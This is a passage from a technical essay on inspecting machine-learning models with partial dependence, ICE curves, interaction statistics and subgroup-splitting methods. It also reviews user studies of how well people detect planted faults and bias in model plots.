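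A slice outside the support deserves more weight if the inputs may stop being correlated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)* describes the interventional version as showing how the model would behave if someone changed its inputs, and Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be the correct choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data. In the pneumonia model, a plot confined to the data would have left out the raised stretch at normal heart rates, and the flaw would have been discovered only after a hospital started recording them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a compromise that computes interventional scores only over realistic combinations of inputs. This avoids the implausible scores, but it would also remove any warning about combinations that are unrealistic today but could become common when a hospital changes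 how it keeps its records.

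## Simulations and datasets: interactions that cancel in an average

Correlated inputs are not the only reason an averaged curve can mislead. It can also hide a strong effect when the inputs are independent and the model fits well. Goldstein and colleagues built an example with three inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}.$$

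When $x_3$ is negative, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in $x_2$. Otherwise it rises by 5. $x_3$ is negative in half the cases, so the average slope is zero.

A boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, was trained on 1,000 simulated cases. Its partial dependence curve over $x_2$ was flat, as if the model did not use that input. The ICE curves, one for each case, formed an X, with some rising steadily and the others falling. Even a plain scatterplot of $y$ against $x_2$ showed the relationship that the averaging had removed.

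The partial dependence curve over $x_3$ was flat too. In the true function, each ICE curve over $x_3$ jumps by $10x_2$ at zero, up for cases with a positive $x_2$ and down for the rest.

### Centred and derivative curves

The X is easy to see because all the lines cross near the same point. ICE curves from real data start at different heights and pile up on each other, which makes it hard to compare their shapes. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre them, by subtracting from each curve its own value at a reference point $t^*$:

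$$\mathrm{cICE}_i(t) = \mathrm{ICE}_i(t) - \mathrm{ICE}_i(t^*).$$

They recommend the smallest or largest observed value as $t^*$. With the smallest, every curve starts at zero, and its height shows how much the prediction differs from its value at $t^*$. In the toy loan dataset, nine of the ten applicants' centred curves over age would stay at zero, and the tenth would jump to 20 at age 62.

In a random forest that predicted Boston house prices, the partial dependence curve over the age of a neighbourhood's homes was nearly flat. The centred curves for individual neighbourhoods spread apart, because the predicted price rose with age in some and fell in others. The differences reached about 14 percent of the full range of prices.

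A derivative ICE curve plots the slope of an ICE curve. If input $j$ doesn't interact with any other, the model has the form $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{\setminus j})$, so every ICE curve over $x_j$ has the slope $g'(x_j)$ and all the derivative curves coincide. Where the curves differ, input $j$ interacts with at least one other input. In the Boston model, the slopes were all close to zero up to an age of about 60 and diverged above it. For $x_3$ in the simulated example, they differed only between −0.025 and 0.025, around the true threshold.

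None of these plots shows which other input is responsible. An analyst can colour the curves by a second input but has to pick the right one. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the Boston curves by number of rooms and found that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median and fall elsewhere.

The same technique revealed a medically relevant pattern in a model trained on 156 patients from a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The partial dependence plot showed no difference between the treatments. For individual patients, however, switching treatment changed the predicted symptom score by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost a fifth of the observed range. The model generally favoured therapy for married patients and paroxetine for unmarried ones.

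### A visual test for additivity

With 156 patients and 37 background variables, the model could have learned this pattern from noise. Goldstein and colleagues checked with a lineup test, in which a viewer tries to pick the real plot from among plots of pure noise. To test whether input $j$ interacts with anything, they proceed as follows:

1. Fit a model of the form $g(x_j) + h(x_{\setminus j})$, which leaves no room for such an interaction.
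2. Take the part of each outcome that this model fails to explain, shuffle these leftovers or flip their signs at random, and add them back to the model's predictions. This gives an artificial dataset without the interaction.
3. Train the original kind of model on the artificial data and draw its ICE curves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real one among them.

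If there is no interaction, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. In the depression trial, the real plot stood out clearly. In a second lineup, which showed the effect of pH in a neural network that rated white wines, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, so the evidence for an interaction was weak. The researchers judged both lineups themselves, so these results are little evidence of how often a new viewer would pick the real plot.

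The test checks whether the interaction exists in the process that produced the data. Someone inspecting a finished model should also care about interactions that fail the test, because an interaction learned from noise changes predictions just as much as a real one.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu proposed a numerical measure of interactions in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). They first centre every partial dependence function so that it averages zero. If inputs $j$ and $k$ don't interact, the two-input function is then the sum of the two one-input functions, and the H-statistic measures how far it departs from that sum:

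$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}.$$

A second version tests one input against all the others together, using the centred model $f$ itself:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[f(x_i) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_{\setminus j}(x_{i,\setminus j})\right]^2}{\sum_i f(x_i)^2}.$$

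In Goldstein and colleagues' example, the statistic detects an interaction that the one-input curves do not show. For the true function, $H_{23}^2$ is 1, because both curves are flat and the whole joint effect is interaction. $H_2^2$ is 0.998 and $H_1^2$ is 0.

Intermediate values are harder to interpret, because a fitted model usually gives a value above zero even for an input that has no effect. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes Friedman and Popescu's solution, which is to compute the statistic repeatedly on models trained on artificial data without interactions and see whether the real value is unusually large. This is much like the lineup test, except that a computer makes the comparison.

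Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, proved that the pairwise statistic also depends on the inputs' separate effects, which enter through the denominator. One of their simulations used four inputs, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the function

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

The formula gives an $H_{12}^2$ of 0.14. Reducing the coefficient of the first term from 1 to 0.1 raised the statistic, to 0.25 by the formula, although the interaction was unchanged. In another variant, the statistic was close to 1 for two interactions, although one was twice as strong as the other. An inspector who ranks pairs by this statistic and plots only the top few could therefore leave out the strongest interaction.

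The pairwise version can also miss an interaction because of the same cancellation that flattens the curves. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with symmetric inputs, every two-input partial dependence function is zero, so $H_{12}^2$ is zero divided by zero. The one-against-all version equals 1 for each input, which proves that each one interacts but doesn't identify which inputs it interacts with. Friedman and Popescu also define a version for three inputs, but a model with 20 inputs has 1,140 triples to check.

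### Splitting the cases until the curves agree

REPID looks for the inputs responsible and draws separate curves for the groups they define. It starts with the ICE curves over one input of interest and shifts each so that its own average is zero, leaving only differences in shape. For a group of cases $G$, the disagreement among the curves is

$$R(G) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in G} \left[\mathrm{ICE}^c_i(t_k) - \mathrm{PD}^c_G(t_k)\right]^2,$$

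where $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are grid points along the axis, $c$ marks a shifted curve, and $\mathrm{PD}^c_G$ is the average of the group's shifted curves. The method tries every threshold on every other input, adds up $R$ for the two resulting groups, and keeps the split with the smallest total. It then splits each group again in the same way until further splits help too little or the groups become too small. In the example with the X, a split at $x_3 = 0$ separates the rising lines from the falling ones and reduces the disagreement to zero.

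Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tested this on a random forest trained on 500 cases. The outcome's slope in $x_2$ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on $x_3$ and on whether $x_1$ was positive. REPID split first on $x_3$, which removed 83.5 percent of the disagreement, and then on $x_1$ in both groups, which removed another 14 percent. It never split on the three irrelevant inputs. Under the true formula, the shares would be 80 and 20 percent, so the forest seems to have learned the weaker interaction less fully.

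REPID can produce a different set of groups for each input of interest, which makes a model with many inputs hard to describe. GADGET, a later method by Herbinger and colleagues, looks for one set of groups that works for several inputs. It chooses each split to minimise the total disagreement across those inputs, and it can use the local slopes behind ALE curves instead of ICE curves.

The choice of curve matters when inputs are correlated. In a simulation much like the example with the X, Herbinger and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 cases and repeated the experiment 30 times. With correlations up to 0.7, all versions of GADGET split on the correct input. At 0.9, the version based on ICE curves chose the wrong input for its first split in 30 percent of the repetitions, while the ALE version chose the correct one every time.

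They also tried the method on records of hourly bike rentals, using a random forest with ten inputs. They first retrained the model many times on shuffled outcomes to measure how much the local slopes disagree by chance. The disagreement exceeded that level for only two inputs, the hour and whether it was a working day. Splitting the data once, into working days and other days, removed 88 percent of the disagreement for these two inputs. On working days, rentals peaked at rush hour and dipped around midday, while other days showed the opposite pattern, and the overall curve had blended the two.

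The screening test missed an interaction with temperature. Herbinger and colleagues suspected from general knowledge that temperature matters too, so they allowed GADGET to split on it. GADGET divided the working days by temperature, which removed a further 15 percent of the disagreement among the effects of hour. The forest had therefore learned an interaction among at least hour, working day and temperature.

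Their other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a model to reproduce its high and low risk ratings for 3,373 African-American and white defendants, using age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white ones, and slightly higher for women than for men.

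GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. Splitting them into these four groups removed 86 percent of the disagreement. The differences by ethnicity and gender were small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger ones with many. They were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few. An inspector who saw only the averages would have underestimated how much ethnicity mattered in those last two groups. This result is about the imitation model, and COMPAS itself may treat these groups differently.

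### What the splits leave out

Some disagreement remains after the splits, and it could include the failure an inspector is looking for. REPID's groups removed 64 percent of the disagreement about the effect of age in a random forest that predicted survival on the Titanic. For a spam filter with 57 inputs, Herbinger and colleagues narrowed these to 12 before running GADGET, and its five groups removed 67 percent of the disagreement. They count this as a reduction from 57 plots to 12, but each of the 12 inputs has a curve for every group, so there are as many as 60 curves.

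Each group also needs a minimum number of cases, which the experiments set between 10 and 100. With a minimum of 10, REPID couldn't split the ten loan applicants, so the one with the large debt would stay in the average. A bigger dataset doesn't necessarily help. The earlier fault occurs when four of 20 independent inputs each fall within a band of width 0.1, so with 10,000 cases, only about ten ICE curves over one of those four inputs would cross it. If each group needed at least 40 cases, at least 30 curves in any group would be normal.

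Because REPID chooses one split at a time, it can also miss interactions among three features. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the slope over $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$. Splitting on $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone leaves an average slope of zero in both groups, so the disagreement is as large as before. Splitting on both would reduce it a great deal, but REPID's criterion doesn't favour the first split because that split brings no improvement by itself.

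Higher-order interactions aren't always this hard to find. In another simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, the slope over $x_1$ depended on up to three other inputs, but each correct split reduced the disagreement on its own. The ICE version of GADGET made the correct second- and third-level splits in 90 percent of the repetitions with a boosted tree model, and in 63 to 73 percent with a random forest.

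### When the ICE curves tangle

Liu and Hiabu simulated a case in which the ICE curves reveal an effect but are hard to interpret. Their function is

$$y = x_1^2\, x_2\, (1 + x_3) + \text{noise},$$

with independent, normally distributed inputs, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ both average −1. The factor $1 + x_3$ averages zero, so the true partial dependence curve over $x_1$ is flat. They trained three kinds of model on 100,000 cases, and all three had nearly flat curves.

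Each ICE curve over $x_1$ is a parabola, $c_i x_1^2$ with $c_i = x_2(1 + x_3)$. Some open upwards and others downwards, their steepness varies widely, and together they form what Liu and Hiabu call a "spaghetti plot". The plot shows that $x_1$ matters, but not that the inputs multiply. To summarise the curves in one line, an analyst would have to choose and justify another statistic, such as their typical size.

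Colouring the curves wouldn't help much. At any given value of $x_2$, half the parabolas open upwards and half downwards. Dividing the cases at $x_3 = -1$ helps a little more, because about three quarters of the parabolas in each group then open the same way. In REPID, a first split on $x_2$ would remove none of the disagreement between the curves, while a first split on $x_3$ would remove about 20 percent.

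When Liu and Hiabu plotted the positive and negative products of their own separable model separately, both curves over $x_1$ showed the parabola.

### How many inputs interact in real models

If real models rarely had interactions among more than two inputs, two-input plots would be enough. One indirect test is to compare additive models that stop at pair terms with models that have no such limit. If the unrestricted models predict no better, higher-order interactions probably add little to typical predictions.

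Liu and Hiabu's benchmark allows this comparison because it includes three kinds of unrestricted tree ensemble and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is an additive model with pair terms. The table gives the EBM's typical error on new cases and the lowest error among the three ensembles.

| Dataset | EBM | Best unrestricted ensemble | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish toxicity | 0.947 | 0.980 | +3% |
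| Abalone age | 2.20 | 2.18 | −1% |
| Computer activity | 2.35 | 2.19 | −7% |
| California housing | 48,866 | 44,971 | −8% |
| Red wine | 0.599 | 0.541 | −10% |
| Miami housing | 91,777 | 82,325 | −10% |
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 17.7 | −13% |
| Brazilian houses | 3,327 | 2,303 | −31% |
| Naval propulsion | 0.0015 | 0.0009 | −40% |
| Auctions | 1,738 | 369 | −79% |

For seven of the ten datasets, the unrestricted models improve on the EBM by at most 13 percent, if at all. These gains may have little to do with interaction order, because two learners with the same limit on order can differ by more than most of the gaps in the table. The EBM and XGBoost with trees of depth two are both limited to pairwise interactions, but XGBoost's error was 13 percent higher than the EBM's for California housing and 24 percent lower for Brazilian houses.

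The comparison has other weaknesses. Each figure comes from a single split of the data, and taking the best of three ensembles favours the unrestricted side. Liu and Hiabu chose these ten datasets from 27 to illustrate where their method did well or badly, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Unrestricted ensembles can also miss interactions that are present. On the social mobility data, a separable model with at most two products had an error of 7.7, less than half the best ensemble's. Liu and Hiabu attribute this to inputs that multiply each other's effects. Such a product can contain interactions of every order, but someone who knows its form needs only one curve per input to describe it.

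### Why accuracy says little about rare faults

A rare error barely changes an average over all cases, as the earlier variance calculation showed. If the fault that occurs only when four inputs are all in their bands adds 50 points to a predicted risk, it raises the typical error only from 10 points to 10.012.

Low-order plots would barely show the fault either. Using functional ANOVA, we attribute 66 percent of the fault's own variance to the four-way term, 29 percent to the three-way terms, 5 percent to the pairs and 0.4 percent to single inputs. A partial dependence curve over one of the four inputs rises by 0.05 points inside the band, and a two-input partial dependence plot rises by 0.5 points.

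Each additional condition of this kind makes the fault ten times rarer, so accuracy is least sensitive to the faults that need the most inputs. An additive model can match an unrestricted one on a benchmark even if the unrestricted one has many such faults. Finding out how many conditions faults usually need requires counting the faults.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiled records of failures in ordinary software and worked out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. One or two conditions were enough for 97 percent of the failures in medical devices, 93 percent in a NASA database system, 76 percent in a web browser and 70 percent in a web server. None of the failures in these four groups needed more than six conditions.

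If faults in trained models were similar to software faults, two-input slices could reveal most of them, but up to 30 percent would depend on more inputs than a slice can vary. One reason to doubt the comparison is that programmers write conditions explicitly, usually a few at a time, whereas a learning algorithm can combine dozens of inputs in a single prediction. Failure records also include only failures that somebody encountered and reported, and a fault that needs six conditions can go unnoticed for years.

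## Experiments on people reading model plots

The odds and bounds so far mostly assume an inspector who notices every failure that a plot shows. Experiments suggest that people miss many of these failures, including professionals looking at the right plot.

### Faults that data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then built the same kinds of problems into a task for 11 participants. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used an additive model and its curves, and the other five used a boosted tree model and plots of its SHAP scores. Everyone received a tutorial and could explore the data, model and plots before answering questions.

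One problem imitated a common way of handling missing data. For a tenth of the people who earned over $50,000, the researchers replaced the true age with 38, the average age in the dataset. This made the predictions spike at exactly 38. Krause and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in medical models. The researchers asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income, so they didn't have to find the right plot themselves. An answer counted as finding the problem if it expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing. Even so, only 4 of the 11 participants found it.

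| Problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate inputs | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Model trained on 1994 data but proposed for use today | 10 |
| Only 20 misclassified people to learn from | 8 |

The last two problems hardly require reading a curve. The researchers asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and most participants could see that 20 cases were too few to suggest improvements. The first four problems were visible in the plots. The 11 participants together found them 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25 percent.

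Some participants saw the spike and rationalized it. One said that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP plot, and reported the highest possible confidence. But the test and the model both used the altered ages, so their agreement was not evidence that the spike was real. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

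A sample of eleven people from one company is too small to estimate a detection rate precisely or to tell whether curves or SHAP plots work better. The 95 percent confidence interval for 4 out of 11 is 11 to 69 percent, so the share of data scientists who would notice such a spike could be anywhere from one in nine to more than half.

### Confidence and accuracy

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models, and asked them what the plots' axes represented. For the plots of single inputs, 1.9 percent accurately explained the score axis, and another 7.5 percent were partly right. About 43 percent only repeated the axis title, and the rest, almost half, did not understand it. Many took the score for the model's prediction or for the person's actual income category. A reader who mistakes one input's contribution for the whole prediction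 can't judge the size of an effect.

The researchers also gave about half of the participants charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, only 18.3 percent rated the model as unready and 14.2 percent were neutral, so about two thirds rated it as ready.

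People who were more confident that they understood the plots scored better on four multiple-choice questions, with a correlation of 0.49. The questions covered facts shown in a chart, such as which input ranked third, so a person could answer them correctly and still mistake a spike at 38 for a fact about income. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

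A later controlled experiment instead measured the conclusions people drew about the data and model. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners census data with two of the earlier faults, the ages of 38 and the duplicated education input. Two groups received ready-made plots, two received interactive dashboards, and a control group had to make any plots themselves, with some code and hints. Compared with the control group, people with ready-made plots spent about a fifth of the time on the task and answered 17 percent less accurately.

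The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. A ready-made plot quickly supplies a plausible answer, whereas someone who has to write code to get a plot must first think about what to plot. The researchers had hoped that interactive dashboards would make people think more carefully, but the groups using them also gave inaccurate answers and reported more mental effort. Accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism. This may still be consistent with the survey, because people can be sure what a chart displays without being sure that the model is sound.

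The control group could draw plots too, so this result suggests that people learn more from plots they had to work to produce, not that plots are useless. The 17 percent covers all the questions about the data and model, so it doesn't measure how often people missed either fault.

### Seeing how a model works and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but the researchers set up the models and chose the apartments so that, with one exception, everyone saw the same predictions.

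A linear model's coefficients are the slopes of its one-input slices, so anyone who sees the coefficients has the information in all those slices. Here, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price. That is reasonably accurate for ordinary apartments but badly wrong for the main test case, an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. No coefficient looks absurd by itself, so to catch the mistake, a participant has to notice that the apartment is odd and make a lower estimate than the model.

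People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect of showing coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate | 0.19 less correction |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices typical of the whole US | 0.34 less correction |
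| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate first, see the prediction, then revise | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | See the prediction, then estimate | 0.37 less correction |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | The same, plus a message that the apartment is unusual | No significant difference |

The comparison leaves out a group in the first two experiments that had no model. In the fourth experiment, the difference was similar, at 0.35, for an even stranger apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For a difference of 0.34, there is about a 59 percent chance that a random participant who couldn't see the coefficients would correct the price more than a random participant who could. These effects are modest, but the researchers had expected the coefficients to help.

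People can understand a model better and still be worse at catching its mistakes. Seeing the coefficients improved people's understanding when there were only two. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model's coefficients were off by $132,000 on average when guessing its predictions, while the other groups were off by $206,000 to $261,000.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is information overload, where the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment itself. The second is anchoring, where a person who understands the model can guess its inflated price and may then stick close to that guess. In the third experiment, participants studied each apartment and wrote down their own price before they saw the model, which could have weakened both effects.

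Anchoring on a guess can't fully explain the effect, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step. The warning made the effect disappear, as one would expect if the problem was attention, but the researchers didn't measure attention directly.

As in the third experiment, an inspector could sketch the expected shape of a curve before looking at the real one. We don't yet know whether this would help, because none of the four experiments directly compared the two procedures. A warning helps only if someone already knows which cases are unusual.

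### Slices that make a biased model look fair

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested slices directly by comparing six displays from five explanation tools, one of which draws, for each input, a slice through the applicant in question. The study had 818 participants, mostly without expertise in machine learning, of whom 438 took part in the main comparison. Each saw only one kind of display.

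The model approved or rejected loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was severely biased, approving 24 percent of men in a test set but only 1.4 percent of women. Participants went through seven scenarios, including one that compared a man and a woman whose other inputs were identical but who received different decisions.

To measure comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed the decision towards approval or rejection. For perceived bias, they asked whether the model was fair and whether it used discriminatory or unnecessary inputs. For trust, participants rated how much they would trust the model to decide on loans for themselves and for others, and said whether they thought it was accurate. The table shows the average total scores.

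| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (bars for each input's weight) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall (stacked arrows) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force (a single divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Slices | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who saw slices understood the model second-worst, perceived the least bias and trusted it the most.

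The comprehension score is somewhat unfair to slices. The other displays, apart from Anchors, directly show how much each input contributes, while a reader of slices has to work it out by comparing how far the curves move. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that slices weren't designed to show importance and that other questions might have suited slices better.

The low score for perceived bias is more worrying, because noticing bias matters more than ranking the inputs to someone checking a lender's compliance. The slice over sex shows the model's output for the same applicant as a man and as a woman, which is very direct evidence that the model treats them differently. Yet readers of these slices perceived less bias than readers of any other display.

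Overall, people who understood the model better trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.28. A statistical analysis suggested that they trusted it less because they noticed more bias. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

Follow-up experiments changed roughly one thing at a time. Adding explicit numbers that appeared as the reader moved the mouse over a slice raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, but lowered trust by 0.26. In another experiment, replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44. People's trust therefore depended partly on how the model behaved, and they didn't distrust every model they understood.

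The last experiment used the same biased model and compared two versions of a display that combined elements of several tools. One version added slices, and the other removed the axes to simplify the display. With the slices, perceived bias was 0.27 lower and trust was 0.20 higher than with the simplified version, while comprehension was almost the same. Because the axes also differed, we can't attribute the whole effect to the slices. Still, the result shows that changing the display alone can make people trust a biased model more.

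Perceived bias is also an imperfect measure of detection. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory simply because it used sex and age as inputs. A high score may therefore reflect a general suspicion of such inputs, and a low score may mean the display drew attention elsewhere.

### Accurate information that doesn't help

More information can increase trust in a faulty model if it has no bearing on the fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

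Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and decided whether each would pass. A baseline group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic facts about the model's origin. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus histograms comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. Everything shown was correct, but none of the additions revealed that the model relied only on race and gender.

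The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, against 69.5 percent for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 percent of the time, against 75.3 percent. They rated their trust in it at 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more information. No participant worked out the rule.

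The evidence on fairness ratings is weaker. The baseline group rated the model as less fair across races than the other groups did, but ratings for gender, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

Correll and colleagues chose an extreme case and designed the additions to mislead, so a typical set of explanations may do less harm. They also didn't test slices, but a slice that misses a failure region is accurate but irrelevant to the failure, much like their histograms. The toy loan model's flat age slice at a debt of 10 is one example. If people respond to such slices as they did to the histograms, adding more would make an inspector more confident without making the failure easier to see.

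This fits the finding that better understanding reduced trust. The displays that Kaufman and colleagues compared all described how the model reached its decisions, and the clearer ones exposed its bias. The additions in the bar exam experiment included no such description.

### Reading interactions

Failures that depend on several inputs are harder to display, and two small studies suggest they are also harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared two ways of showing how the hour of the day affects predicted bike rentals. The first gave separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off, like REPID's groups. The second used an additive model with pair terms, which spreads the hour's effect over one curve and several heatmaps.

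The 25 participants answered 54 percent of the questions correctly with the separate curves and 34 percent with the heatmaps. These scores come from only two questions. When asked how many hours it would take for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, 10 of the 25 were right with the curves and 3 with the heatmaps. On the other question, 17 were right with the curves and 14 with the heatmaps.

The benefit went almost entirely to the 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert. They got 65.4 percent right with the curves and 30.8 percent with the heatmaps. The percentages imply that the other 12 got 10 of 24 answers right with the curves and 9 of 24 with the heatmaps, so expertise didn't seem to help with heatmaps.

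The comparison favoured the curves because everyone used them first, after a warm-up with the same kind of plot on a simpler model, and had no warm-up for the heatmaps. Fatigue or lack of practice may explain part of the gap. The study supports the claim that these particular heatmaps were hard to use, but with only 25 people and two questions, it gives only a rough idea of how much better the curves are.

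The experiment also illustrates a limit on the earlier result that two-input slices can determine a whole model of order two. The heatmaps and the curve together contained everything needed to answer the questions, but most people couldn't combine them correctly, even for a single input. The separate curves were easier, but people still got almost half of those questions wrong, even though they had answered 83 percent of the warm-up questions correctly.

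*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that builds up an interaction one input at a time. It starts with a chosen case and averages the model's predictions over real cases that resemble it on the selected inputs. For bike rentals, the user might begin with a curve of predicted rentals by hour for all days, then narrow it to weekends, and then to weekends in winter. Each curve is an average over a subset of the data, so it stays close to the region where there is data.

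One optional view separates the effect of a newly added input into a vertical shift of the curve and an interaction. A dotted line shows where the curve would be with only the shift, and the gap between this line and the real curve is the interaction. All five machine-learning experts who tested the tool struggled with this view. Three eventually felt they understood it, but the study reports no test of whether they did.

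With only five participants, the result is compatible with anywhere from about half to all of such experts finding the view difficult. The experts still gave the tool an excellent usability score of 82 out of 100, so a tool can be pleasant to use even if its display of interactions is hard to understand. All five also kept changing the inputs to see how the prediction changed, in effect exploring slices by hand.

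### The missing miss rate

A guarantee based on clean plots requires knowing how often readers miss a failure that a plot shows. None of these experiments measured this for faults planted in a model and displayed as partial dependence, ICE or additive-model curves. The test with the spike at age 38 comes closest, but the researchers planted the spike in the data, only 11 people looked for it, and the count combines additive-model curves with SHAP plots.

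If an inspector never misses a failure, the rule of three limits the share of slices containing a failure to about 1 percent after 300 clean slices. If the inspector notices 4 failures in 11, as in that result, the limit rises to 2.75 percent. At a detection rate of 11 percent, the lower end of the confidence interval, it rises to about 9 percent.

Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that an inspector has a fresh chance of noticing each failure. The participant who accepted the spike at 38 because the plot showed it might accept a similar spike in every plot, in which case looking at more slices would not help. Adding inspectors could help more. If each had an independent 4 in 11 chance of noticing a failure, there would be about a 96 percent chance that at least one of seven inspectors noticed it. But people with the same training may well miss the same failures.

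The 11 data scientists were unfamiliar with the dataset, and a specialist who knew the subject might notice more. But they were given a question that pointed to the right plot, while an inspector may have to find one odd curve among hundreds.

A useful experiment would plant faults of several sizes and interaction orders and have people search for them without hints. To show with 95 percent confidence that readers miss a particular fault at most 10 percent of the time, 29 readers would have to look for it and all find it. The experiment would also need plots without faults to measure false alarms, because a reader who calls every curve suspicious would miss no faults, and people are likely to see more patterns in noise as they search more plots.

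## Experiments on analysts searching through many plots

An inspector who looks at more plots will catch more faults, but will also raise more false alarms. A model with 20 inputs has 190 two-input maps. If the inspector flags 5 percent of maps that contain no fault, they will raise about $190 \times 0.05 = 9.5$ false alarms on a sound model. If the maps are independent, the chance of raising no false alarms is $0.95^{190}$, or about 1 in 17,000.

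Adding inspectors has the same drawback. If seven inspectors each flag 5 percent of sound maps independently, together they will flag about 57 of the 190.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare faults are, not on how many plots the inspector sees. The fault described earlier, which needs four of 20 inputs to be in their bands, appears in about 7 of 10,000 random slices. An inspector who never missed it would still raise about 500 false alarms over those slices, or about 70 for each time they caught the fault. An inspector who required stronger evidence before raising an alarm would raise fewer false ones but would be more likely to miss the fault.

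The 5 percent figure is an assumption. Several experiments have measured how often people report patterns that aren't real, though mostly in plots of data rather than slices of a model.

### False patterns in free exploration

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) generated data so that they knew its true patterns. The records described customers of a fictional shopping site or people's sleep, with 10 or 12 variables each. The researchers paired the variables at random, correlated the two variables in each pair, and left everything else independent. They gave each of 28 students a new dataset with 300 or 1,000 records. The students, who had all taken a statistics course, had up to 15 minutes to explore the data with a program that drew histograms and heatmaps. The researchers asked them to write down "any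 reliable observations".

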